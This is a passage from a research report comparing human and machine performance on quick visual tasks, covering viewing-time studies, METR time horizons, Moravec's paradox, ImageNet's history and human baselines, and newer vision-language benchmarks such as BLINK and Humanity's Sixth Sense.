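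Most of the photographs were easy for people. Slightly under 90 per cent of measured performance on the two collections came from these easy images, so a model could earn a high score while doing poorly on the rest. ObjectNet was no less skewed towards easy images, even though its designers had tried to make it more varied. The researchers suspect that quick votes among labellers remove hard pictures. A benchmark of quick visual tasks will have the same problem, because its builders keep only the questions on which people promptly agree.

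Model accuracy fell as minimum viewing time rose. The table gives the percentage correct for ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and for a large version of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text.

| Minimum viewing time | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ObjectNet | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 94.4 | 80.3 | 98.1 | 97.4 |
| 50 ms | 95.5 | 79.7 | 97.1 | 93.8 |
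| 100 ms | 85.2 | 62.9 | 92.6 | 88.7 |
| 150 ms | 84.7 | 53.3 | 91.0 | 81.3 |
| 250 ms | 79.6 | 44.8 | 86.0 | 78.2 |
| 10 s | 64.7 | 27.0 | 72.3 | 70.1 |

People in a laboratory version of the experiment were almost perfect when they had 10 seconds, even on the hardest images, but this version included only 12 people and 200 of the photographs. The online viewers scored about 10 percentage points lower, probably because they were distracted.

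The bottom row covers pictures that most people missed at 250 milliseconds but recognised when they had 10 seconds. Some might take half a second and others five seconds, so that row straddles the forecast's one-second limit. Even without that row, ResNet-50's score fell by 15 points on ImageNet and 35 on ObjectNet between the 17-millisecond and 250-millisecond pictures, which are all well within the limit.

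The two ResNet-50 columns also show that the network's accuracy depended on the source of the photographs, which viewing time did not predict. People found the two collections about equally hard, but ResNet-50 did no better on the easiest ObjectNet pictures than on the ImageNet pictures that took people 250 milliseconds. Changing the source lowered its accuracy as much as a fifteenfold increase in the viewing time people needed. ResNet-50 had learned from ImageNet photographs alone, so unfamiliar angles and backgrounds probably account for much of the drop. For CLIP, the difference between the two collections on the easiest pictures was less than one point.

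Gordon (2023) reports in *Image recognition accuracy*, a summary for MIT News, that larger models improved considerably on simple images and less on hard ones. The detailed results support a narrower claim. Going from an 18-layer ResNet to a 152-layer one raised accuracy on the hardest ImageNet pictures from 49 to 73 per cent, while accuracy on the easiest stayed at about 94. But the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet shrank only on the easiest pictures, from 18 points to 8, and grew on the hardest from 28 to 42. CLIP was an exception, for reasons the researchers don't know. Going from one of its smaller versions to the large one cut the drop on the hardest pictures from 15 points to 2.

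All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones would presumably do better in every row. The researchers also cropped each photograph around its object, so the task didn't test finding objects in a cluttered scene.

### Shapes that people have to work through one by one

In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) measured people's reaction times instead of flashing pictures at them. They suspected that vision-language models fail when a task requires moving attention from one part of an image to the next. These models can reason step by step, but they do it in words, and some visual steps are hard to put into words.

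The researchers tested this with three tasks. People and models looked at six geometric figures and picked the one that broke a rule the other five followed, such as two lines being parallel. They counted one to eight blobs, which were either well separated or heavily overlapping, and either all one colour or all different colours. They also judged whether two letters at different angles were the same or mirror images.

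The models were GPT-4o and three others of its generation. On the odd-one-out task, the correlation between people's reaction time and the models' accuracy was −0.73 across 37 geometric rules, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. On the letters, it was −0.88 across rotations of up to 90 degrees. The researchers also report −0.97 for counting, but do not make clear which two quantities it relates.

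These correlations are high partly because they compare averages, and averaging over many trials removes noise. Reaction time would predict success on any single picture less well. It's also unclear whether time itself matters. In Budny and colleagues' counting results, people's accuracy fell from about 99 per cent for separate blobs to about 70 per cent for overlapping ones, although they write that it held up across conditions. On the odd-one-out task, people's accuracy predicted the models' accuracy (a correlation of 0.75) about as well as people's speed did. Slow responses may be just one sign that a picture is hard for both people and models.

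Reaction time didn't predict the effect of colour. The models counted overlapping blobs correctly 44 per cent of the time when the blobs were all the same colour, and 62 per cent when each had its own colour. People weren't significantly faster or more accurate when the colours differed. Different colours help a model keep track of the blobs in words, as "the red one" and then "the blue one", but people apparently don't need that help.

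The researchers then gave OpenAI's o3 model tools for cropping and rotating images and tested it on 400 of the harder trials. The table compares its percentage correct with the reasoning models' average on the same trials.

| Task | People | Reasoning models, no tools | o3 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters rotated 90° to 270° | 75 | 48 | 89 |
| Odd one out, complex rules | 58 | 49 | 66 |
| Eight separate blobs, one colour | 97 | 79 | 100 |
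| Eight overlapping blobs, one colour | 74 | 9 | 10 |

Without tools, the models did no better than chance (50 per cent) on the rotated letters. With a tool that rotates images, o3 beat people, even though the time people need for the task hadn't changed. The tools didn't help with the overlapping blobs, because cropping can't separate shapes that lie on top of one another. The time people took poorly predicted which of these failures an engineer could fix.

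Much of this also lies outside the forecast. At the counting rates given earlier, a person needs about two seconds to count eight dots (3 × 52 + 5 × 359 milliseconds), and overlapping shapes surely take longer. If models are bad at moving attention around an image, that will hurt them most on tasks that take people more than a second. It could still hurt them on tasks that take just under a second, because people can look at several points in that time.

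### Time horizons

Outside vision, the standard way to relate human time to machine performance comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish tasks that take people an hour in minutes. These people are closer to new hires than to someone who knows the project well.

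To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(*h*/*t*)))

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software and research tasks it averages about 0.6, so each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a 100-minute horizon should complete 88 per cent of 10-minute tasks and 12 per cent of 1,000-minute tasks. On one-second tasks it should fail about once in 1,900 attempts.

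The same calculation works for the photographs. CLIP's odds of success were about 52 to 1 on ImageNet pictures that people needed 17 milliseconds to recognize, and about 6 to 1 on those that took 250 milliseconds. That is just under four doublings of viewing time, so the odds fell by a factor of about 1.7 per doubling. For ResNet-50, the factor was about 1.5. The comparison is loose because the length of a flash isn't the same as working time, but machine difficulty rose with human time at a similar rate in two very different tasks, recognizing objects and debugging programs.

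Difficulty for machines doesn't rise with human time in every field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to existing benchmarks in several fields. On competitive programming problems, the time people needed predicted difficulty strongly. For questions about videos, METR had only the video's length as a measure of human time, and it predicted very little. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 per cent of questions correctly for videos under two minutes long and 67 per cent for videos lasting 30 minutes to an hour. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video may depend on only a couple of moments in it, so the number of steps doesn't grow with the length. This fits the earlier compounding-error calculation, in which long tasks are hard because they contain many steps. Video length is also a poor measure of human time, because a person can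 skip ahead.

METR left a benchmark out of its main comparison if human time was too weakly related to success for most models. That is reasonable, because a time horizon means little without that relationship. But it also means that the comparison mostly covers fields where human time was already known to be related to success.

### The same minute in different fields

Even in fields where time predicts difficulty, horizons differ widely. As of March 2025, METR put the horizons of the best models at 50 to 200 minutes for software, competition mathematics and science questions. For visual computer use, such as changing a setting by clicking through menus, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. These horizons were roughly two years behind the others but doubling about as fast, so they are presumably much longer now. The estimate was rough, because it came from overall scores on very few benchmarks.

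OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, is one of those benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that people complete about 73 per cent of the tasks, taking a median of about 112 seconds, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40 per cent. If a minute of clicking were as easy for a model as a minute of programming, a model with a 100-minute horizon should have completed about 97 per cent of 112-second tasks.

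Poor vision explains some of the shortfall. OSWorld found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 per cent of the failures it examined. However, METR found similarly short horizons on WebArena, where systems can read a web page's structure as text instead of looking at it, so something besides vision must also have limited them.

Fields also improve at different speeds. On most of the benchmarks that METR compared, horizons doubled every two to six months. For Tesla's self-driving software, which METR had to measure by a different method, the doubling time was about 20 months.

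Time horizons vary widely even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, as of March 2026, publicly available models had a 50 per cent horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and don't require new ideas. That is around 20 times longer than their horizon on METR's own tasks; the post's author had expected about four times. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, based partly on private trials. In two of these, models did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on large projects after an hour or two of written guidance. The horizon for 90 per cent reliability is much shorter.

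Checking matters because a model can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat the process for days. A bad decision early on does little harm if a test exposes it later. Redwood Research distinguishes work that a model can check for itself from work that developers can score during training but the model can't check. The author thinks models are much better at the first kind than the second, and that performance drops less between the second kind and work that is hard for anyone to check.

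On most quick visual tasks, a model can't check its own answer, even though developers can score it. Developers can compare a model's answer to "which cup is nearer?" with the answers of a panel of viewers. But a model that has misjudged the picture gets no error message, and it may make the same mistake if it looks again. Being able to check their work seems to be what has helped models most on programming projects that take people months, and models lack that help on most visual tasks that people finish in a second.

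In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Some of this variation favours machines; for example, Epoch AI points out that they can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could play draughts and pass intelligence tests at an adult level, but were far behind a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving around.

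His explanation was that natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is very recent. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, made a similar case in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Jitendra Malik*. Animals that could both move and see appeared about 500 million years ago, and each ability made the other more useful, because an animal that can swim towards food needs to know where the food is. The commenter who replied to Ngo estimated that the tools of abstract thought are about a ten-thousandth as old.

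Malik also explained that this keeps surprising people because almost none of the brain's work on vision is conscious, even though it involves a large part of the cortex. People can feel the difficulty of playing chess or proving a theorem, but seeing a chair feels effortless. In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT proposed a summer project on vision that included many of the problems researchers still work on.

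The evolutionary explanation gives a good reason to expect people to be excellent at seeing and mediocre at algebra. A machine therefore needs much more skill to match people at seeing than at algebra. The explanation also accounts for the failures of early programmers, who had to write down rules for seeing without access to the rules their own brains used. That obstacle matters less now, because a neural network can learn from examples even when nobody can explain them.

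An ability's evolutionary age is a weak guide to how hard a particular task is for machines. Animals could tell objects apart long before anyone spoke, yet machines overtook people on ImageNet's version of that task by 2017. The usual examples of Moravec's paradox are also the surprising ones, and they leave out the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both. Measuring how often the paradox holds would require a broad list of tasks, chosen without knowing how machines perform on them.

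### Research mathematics and a glance at a photograph

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. An ordinary adult would almost certainly solve none of them, but GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Guo and colleagues found that the same model scored 53.6 per cent on Humanity's Sixth Sense, the benchmark of intuitive judgements, while people scored 93.1. Nearly half of the questions are about video clips, some of which surely last longer than a second, but the scores barely change when only still images are counted. On those, the model scored 55.6 per cent and people scored 94.1.

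A second benchmark supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra got 65.6 per cent of them right even when one success in three attempts was enough, and only 27.5 per cent of the questions in the counting category. But the benchmark excludes questions that models had already mastered, which makes it useful for finding weaknesses, so the 65.6 per cent understates how well the model does on easy pictures in general.

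Part of the contrast between mathematics and perception comes from the tests' design and scoring. A mathematics problem has one definite answer, and a model can often check parts of its working by calculation. Humanity's Sixth Sense requires free-text answers and gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion on a list. But people faced the same marking and scored almost 40 points higher, so strict marking can't account for most of the gap. Guo and colleagues did not hold people to a one-second limit, however.

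This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a task's length determines its difficulty. METR's formula predicts that a model with a 100-minute horizon would fail about one in 1,900 one-second tasks, but GPT-6 Astra failed nearly half of these. The result also counts against Ngo's prediction, from his *t*-AGI framework, that machines able to match experts on tasks 100 times longer would far surpass any human on the short ones. Ngo was describing cognitive tasks in general, so he could reply that these questions are an exception, but the forecast in this report covers every visual task people complete in under a second.

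### One horizon for each kind of task

These findings are compatible if each kind of task has its own value of *h* in METR's formula, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Longer tasks are harder than shorter ones of the same kind, but *h* can vary from seconds to months between kinds. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered slightly more than half of the questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense, so its *h* for them is roughly the time people take to answer, which is probably a few seconds at most. This assumes that time predicts difficulty for such questions, which nobody has tested.

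The time people need should predict how hard tasks of the same kind are for machines, because those tasks differ mainly in the amount of work. Two programming problems, for example, draw on the same training data, and a model can check its answers to both in the same way. A programming problem and a question about who looks nervous differ in training data, in how a model can check its answers, and in the amount of work, and people are also much better at one than the other. How long each takes a person is very little help in predicting those other differences.

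So human time helps predict the order of progress within a category. Machines should count three birds on a wire reliably before they count six, and recognise a bicycle in plain view before one behind two prams. Human time is far less useful for predicting which category will come last, because quick visual tasks all take people about the same time. METR notes that the date when AI automates research, or the economy as a whole, probably depends on progress in the last skills to be automated. The same is true of this forecast if it requires machines to match people in every category.

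## How quickly have machines saturated vision benchmarks?

When the ImageNet Challenge began in 2010, machines missed more than a quarter of the answers. Within five years, they beat a trained person. Machines took ten years to catch up with people when answers on the same kind of photographs were scored more fairly. On everyday objects, they probably still trailed the best people after twelve years. These times depend on which people the machines were compared with, how the answers were scored and where the pictures came from.

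### A thousand labels and five guesses

The contest had about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, from "restaurant" to individual breeds of dog, and 100,000 test photographs. Every test photograph had exactly one official label, even if it showed a desk, a lamp and a laptop. The organisers therefore let a program name five categories for each photograph and marked the answer correct if any of them matched the label. This is called top-5 scoring, while top-1 scoring allows only one guess.

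The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives the winners' error rates up to 2014. The last two figures in the table come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Xerox and partners | 25.8 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 |
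| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 |

The organisers changed some of the categories in 2011 and 2012, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable with the rest. AlexNet's result still stands out, because the runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, and by 2014 all the leading entrants used such networks.

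Between 2012 and 2017, the winning error rate on ImageNet halved about every 21 months. Li and Krishna put the best error rate at 1.2 per cent in 2022, so the next halving took around five years. Vision research didn't necessarily slow down, because ImageNet had many faulty labels, and even a program that saw perfectly would lose marks on them.

### Karpathy's minute per picture

The human error rate usually cited for ImageNet, 5.1 per cent, comes from one person, whom Karlsson identifies in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* as Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford. Karlsson complains that researchers were still using Karpathy's score as the human baseline a decade later.

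Karpathy practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. For each photograph, he chose five categories from a list of all 1,000, which showed 13 example pictures per category. He and a second volunteer averaged about a minute per photograph. They recognised some at once but needed several minutes for certain dogs, birds and monkeys. In 2014 GoogLeNet still made more errors than Karpathy, getting 6.8 per cent of his 1,500 photographs wrong.

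Karpathy's lead lasted until February 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94 per cent. The system combined the answers of six networks. The best single network had an error rate of 5.71 per cent, which was worse than Karpathy's. ResNet, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes as the first to beat the human score, came later that year.

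A lead of 0.16 percentage points over Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 photographs, is well within sampling error. The standard error of his score is √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or about 0.6 points, so his true error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 to 6.2 per cent. ResNet's 3.57 per cent was the first winning score clearly below that range.

The choice of person mattered more than the sampling error. The second volunteer practised on only 100 photographs and got 12 per cent of 258 test photographs wrong. If he had been the baseline, machines would have overtaken people in 2013, with Clarifai's 11.7 per cent. At least one of the two men was right on 97.6 per cent of the 204 photographs they both labelled, and no winner beat that until 2017. The same small experiment could therefore support a date of 2013, 2015 or 2017, depending on the baseline.

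### Dog breeds and forgotten categories

Karpathy made about 76 errors. In 28 of them he confused similar animals, which is understandable in a test with more than 120 kinds of dog. In 18 he didn't think of the right category, and in four the 13 example pictures hadn't shown how varied a category was. If he had got those 50 right, his error rate would have been 26 ÷ 1,500, or 1.7 per cent, lower than any winner of the contest has achieved.

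GoogLeNet had different weaknesses. It made about 102 errors on the same photographs, and 22 of them involved small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand. Karpathy made no errors of that kind. Another 13 of GoogLeNet's errors were on photographs altered with colour filters, and six were on drawings, statues, soft toys or shadows. It confused similar species only seven times.

An ordinary adult can quickly see that an animal is a dog, or name the object in many of the pictures with a quill or a filter, but can't quickly choose among 120 kinds of dog. Machines overtook Karpathy largely because they were better at the slow, specialised part of ImageNet, while he remained better at much of the quick part. Kaiming He and colleagues acknowledged at the time that their result didn't show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, and that machines still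 made obvious mistakes with everyday things. Their system missed "letter opener" 49 per cent of the time and "spotlight" 38 per cent, even with five guesses.

### How long it took to pass an untrained person

In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, studied how long machines take to go from beginner to expert level. The group used Karpathy's score for a trained person. To get scores for untrained people, members of the group and a few friends took the test with no time limit. Five people scored between 74 and 89 per cent, with a median of 81.

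By that standard, AlexNet passed an untrained person in 2012, and machines passed a trained one in 2015. AI Impacts estimated that machines had taken over 14 years to reach the untrained level, counting from the release of LeNet, an early convolutional network, in 1998. That starting point is debatable because LeNet read handwritten digits and ImageNet didn't exist yet. Machines took two years to reach the untrained level if we count from the first ImageNet contest.

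*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a separate project with guidance from AI Impacts' Rick Korzekwa, found that machines took three years to reach beginner level, two more to reach average human level and another two to reach superhuman level. It also starts from 2010, but treats Karpathy as the average human, whereas AI Impacts treats him as a trained expert. It defines a beginner as someone with about twice his error rate and superhuman performance as half his error rate.

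The forecast uses an ordinary adult as its standard, and 2012 is a doubtful date for parity with that standard at naming objects. The organisers found that the most common mistake among untrained people was failing to consider a category because they didn't know it was on the list. AI Impacts' volunteers presumably lost many of their marks that way, and a five-year-old could identify most of the things in the photographs they got wrong.

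### Correct answers that ImageNet marked wrong

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that more than a fifth of ImageNet's pictures contain at least two objects from its categories. In nearly a third of those, the official label didn't name the object people considered the main one.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) set out to replace ImageNet's labels in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. They collected suggested labels from a range of models and had five people judge whether each one applied to the picture. A model's top guess counted as correct if it matched any accepted label. Recent progress looked smaller on this measure. Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models they tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

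Some of the progress on ImageNet apparently came from models learning which of several correct labels tended to be the official one, which has nothing to do with seeing. For example, most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that saw everything perfectly and named one of the correct labels at random would have matched the official label about 30 per cent of the time. Two of the leading models matched it 71 per cent of the time. People who haven't studied the data set can't know which label is usually chosen.

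The organisers found wrong labels on about five of Karpathy's 1,500 photographs, or 0.3 per cent. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 6 per cent of labels were wrong in a different set of ImageNet pictures, after models flagged likely errors and crowd workers checked them. The estimates probably differ because the two groups had different ideas of what counts as wrong. If the higher estimate is roughly right for the contest's pictures too, SENet's error rate of 2.25 per cent was lower than the share of wrong labels. This is possible because a program with five guesses can name both the real object and the one that a labeller would have mistaken it for.

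Faulty labels made machines look worse as well as better. Beyer and colleagues found that when a strong model's answer differed from the official label, people preferred the model's answer more often than not. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes an analysis of a 2016 entry with an error rate of 3.3 per cent. Only 43 per cent of those errors were clearly the program's fault.

### New photographs of the same things

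A more serious objection to the ImageNet result is that it may depend on the particular photographs in the test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, now known as ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures with similar upload dates, also from Flickr, and gave crowd workers the same instructions. Models' top-1 accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set than on the original. The best model, from 2018, fell from 96 to 90 per cent in top-5 accuracy, which is in the range of the 2013 and 2014 contest winners.

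The obvious suspicion is that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test pictures. If so, the newest models should have suffered most. They suffered least, and the models finished in almost the same order on both sets. Recht and colleagues summarised the pattern with a straight line:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The fitted line predicts that a model scoring 83 per cent on the old pictures would score about 72 per cent on the new ones. It also predicts that a model with a perfect score on the old pictures would get 9 per cent of the new ones wrong, but the line was fitted to models that scored between 21 and 83 per cent, so it may not hold at 100 per cent.

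Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest candidates, the models regained almost all of their original accuracy. That fits the pattern described earlier, in which models are less accurate on pictures that people need to view for longer.

People could still have found the new pictures just as hard. To find out, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested five members of their research team on 1,000 pictures from each set (*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*). The five trained for about two months, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog show judge. They made one guess per picture, which counted as correct if it matched any of the labels a panel had already accepted for that picture. The table gives the percentage correct, with averages calculated from the five individual scores.

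| | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| Best model in 2020 | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Average of the five people | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| Best person on each set | 97.3 | 96.7 |

By this fairer scoring, machines matched the average trained person on the original pictures in 2020, five years after the famous result. Models from early 2015 were 3 to 9 points behind the same people. On the new pictures, the people did about as well as before, but the best model fell five points behind their average, even though it had trained on a billion pictures from Instagram.

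Three of the five people had helped decide the acceptable labels for these pictures at least six months earlier, which might have given them an advantage. But the highest score on the original pictures came from someone who had not seen them before the test.

The gap was wider on the 590 categories of inanimate objects, which people can recognise without knowing breeds. The best person got more than 99 per cent right on both sets, while the best model got 95 per cent on the original pictures and 89 per cent on the new ones. This is the ImageNet comparison closest to a set of quick visual tasks, and the one in which machines did worst.

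ObjectNet, the collection of household objects photographed in people's homes, was a much harder new set of pictures. Andrei Barbu and colleagues, who released it in 2019, asked for photos of objects in unusual positions, from odd angles and against varied backgrounds. Models that did well on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 points on it. In the later viewing-time experiment, CLIP never lost more than about ten points, so broader training had removed most of the problem.

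Machines did beat one human baseline, even on new photographs. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten simple categories, such as dogs, horses and trucks. Karpathy scored 94 per cent on it in 2011, when the best program managed about 80. By 2019 the best model scored 98.4 per cent on the original pictures and 95.5 on new ones that Recht and colleagues had collected. One person's score on the original pictures is a weak baseline, but anyone can tell a dog from a truck, so the win didn't depend on specialised knowledge.

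### The mistakes that remained in 2022

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined all 676 mistakes that a leading model made on the ImageNet pictures with several acceptable labels. A panel of five reviewed each one. In one case, the model had labelled a yellow car as a taxi, although nothing on the car identified it as one. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, looked up taxis in that city, and found that the model was right.

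The panel discounted 298 of the supposed mistakes because the model's answer was correct or arguable, or because the original label was faulty. This raised the model's accuracy from 96.3 to 97.9 per cent, slightly above the best person in Shankar and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is loose because the pictures weren't identical and the panel reviewed only the model's answers. On objects alone, the model reached 98.0 per cent, below the best person's 99.

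A person who understood the categories would find about 41 per cent of the remaining 378 mistakes obviously wrong. In one, the model mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. That makes about 154 blunders in roughly 18,000 pictures, or fewer than one in a hundred. This is excellent for sorting holiday photographs, but on the strict reading of the forecast, even rare blunders matter if enough of them belong to one category. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 pictures that several top models got badly wrong, as a test on which future models should be nearly perfect.

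### Tests for models that answer questions

By the early 2020s, researchers could no longer learn much about the best systems by testing whether they could name the object in a photograph. Newer tests, designed for vision-language models, also cover the depth, position and number of objects. Two from 2024 became especially well known because their questions look trivial.

BLINK, by Xingyu Fu and colleagues, contains 3,807 multiple-choice questions in 14 categories. One asks which of two marked points is closer to the camera. Another asks which point in a second photograph corresponds to a marked point in the first. Its creators chose tasks that they thought people could do "within a blink". People scored 95.7 per cent. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model when they ran the test, scored 51.3. Guessing would have earned 38.1, so GPT-4V covered less than a quarter of the distance between guessing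 and human performance:

(51.3 − 38.1) / (95.7 − 38.1) ≈ 0.23

Specialist vision programs did much better than GPT-4V on several of the tasks, so machines could already extract the relevant information from the pictures. But the forecast requires a single general system that can do this across the whole range of tasks, and none could.

Some of BLINK's categories, such as puzzles from intelligence tests, don't belong in a test of one-second tasks because they take most people much longer than that. A model could match people on the whole benchmark and still trail them on the quick tasks, or the other way round.

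*Vision language models are blind*, by Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, tests models on plain drawings instead of photographs. Its seven tasks include saying whether two circles overlap, counting how many times two lines cross, and naming the letter with a red oval around it. Four leading models averaged a little under 60 per cent, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got roughly three-quarters right. The researchers assumed that people would score 100 per cent. That is reasonable for the circles but less reasonable for counting the rows and columns of a grid or tracing coloured routes on a made-up underground map, and those two tasks also take people longer than a second.

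The title claims too much, since a blind system couldn't have got most of the answers right. Still, an unusual background or an ambiguous label can't explain why a model misjudges two circles drawn on a white page.

Saturating a test like this would be weak evidence of general progress. A computer can generate millions of drawings of circles and lines with perfect answer keys, so a developer who wanted a high score could train a model on these exact tasks. The skill might not carry over to similar problems, just as o3's success at counting separate blobs didn't carry over to overlapping ones. BLINK's photographs are harder to mass-produce, so a high score there would be stronger evidence.

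### Years from launch to parity

The table below uses accuracy rather than error and counts years from each test's launch. A dash means the table gives no date, not that every current model falls short.

| Test | Human baseline | Early machine score | Parity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (2009) | 94%, one person | about 80% in 2011 | by 2019 | 10 at most |
| ImageNet, five guesses (2010) | 81%, median of five untrained people | 71.8% | 2012 | 2 |
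| ImageNet, five guesses (2010) | 94.9%, one trained person | 71.8% | 2015 | 5 |
| ImageNet, any acceptable label (2010) | 95.2%, average of five trained people | 84.2% (ResNet-50) | 2020 | 10 |
| ImageNetV2, any acceptable label (2019) | 94.6%, average of five trained people | 89.6% in 2020 | – | – |
| ObjectNet (2019) | nearly 100% in a later, easier version | 40 to 45 points below ImageNet | – | – |
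| BLINK (2024) | 95.7% | 51.3% | – | – |
| *Vision language models are blind* (2024) | 100%, assumed | about 75% | – | – |

The three completed ImageNet rows cover the same contest and much the same machines, yet the time to parity ranges from two years to ten. This difference comes entirely from the baseline and the scoring rule. People can therefore cite the comparison with untrained volunteers to argue that machines catch up quickly, or the object categories, on which the best people were apparently still ahead in 2022, to argue the opposite.

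The two tests from 2024 are too recent to count as slow to saturate. By October 2026 they had been out for less than three years, and at the same point after ImageNet's release, the best program was still making more than twice as many errors on it as Karpathy. But GPT-6 Astra's poor result on Humanity's Sixth Sense shows that the general problem has persisted.

### The tests that people remember

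The tests in the table are not a random sample of quick visual tasks, so the average of their times is not a reliable estimate for such tasks in general. A test becomes well known if current models do poorly on it but researchers can still make progress. People soon forget a test that models pass in its first month, and most researchers move on from one whose scores don't improve for years. That leaves the tests that took a moderate time, however widely difficulty varies across all quick visual tasks.

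A benchmark's fame also speeds up progress on it. A good ImageNet result could make a researcher's career, so dozens of teams worked on naming objects in photographs. Nobody has organised a yearly contest on judging whether a sofa would fit through a door, so machines might take much longer to master that task even if it is no harder than naming objects.

Leaving out unfinished cases also makes the average time too short. Suppose ten tests launch in the same year, and machines match people on five of them after four years and on the other five after twenty. Someone who averages the completed cases ten years after launch will get four years, but the true average is twelve.

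There is also a bias in the other direction, because test designers often remove questions that current models already answer correctly, as HumanSightBench did. Models can therefore score low on a new test at first even when they are good at most questions of that kind. The time to parity then describes the hardest remaining questions, not the whole category.

Counting from a benchmark's launch also leaves out much of the work that made the result possible. Researchers had been working on object recognition long before 2010, and Pascal VOC, an earlier contest with far fewer categories, had been running since 2005. Measured from launch, ImageNet took five years to reach parity with Karpathy, but AI Impacts counts from 1998 and puts the same achievement at 17 years. A new category of visual task may go faster because of what researchers have learned since, or it may need an idea that no one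 has had yet.

These biases matter least if the forecast is about matching people on average, because popular tests cover a good share of what people see at a glance. If machines must match people in every category, the date depends on the category that takes longest, which could easily be one without a famous test.

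## Which quick visual tasks do the best models still fail?

By late 2026, the best models could name an object in plain view about as well as people. They were still much worse at judging whether one thing was within reach of another, which way something was facing, and what people in a scene were doing. In many other fields, machines have caught up quickly. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that models now take only months to saturate tests that researchers expected to stay hard for years, and that by 2025 AI had passed the human baseline on several of the benchmarks the report follows.

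The most detailed evidence on quick vision comes from Humanity's Sixth Sense, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 per cent and people scored 93.1. Three older tests cover shapes, lines and misleading pictures. None of the four is built around a one-second limit, so it isn't immediately clear which failures count against the forecast.

### Inferring what a picture doesn't show

Guo and colleagues, most of whom work at the companies Scale AI and Elorian, started with 3,466 questions that annotators had written about freely licensed pictures and video clips. Reviewers cut these to 1,164 in a first round, 559 in a second and 522 in a third. Of those 522, 288 concern still images and 234 concern clips.

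The reviewers kept a question only if they all agreed on the answer and any attentive adult could reach it without calculation or special training. The question also had to require an inference beyond what the picture showed. If enlarging the right part of the picture made the answer obvious, they rejected the question.

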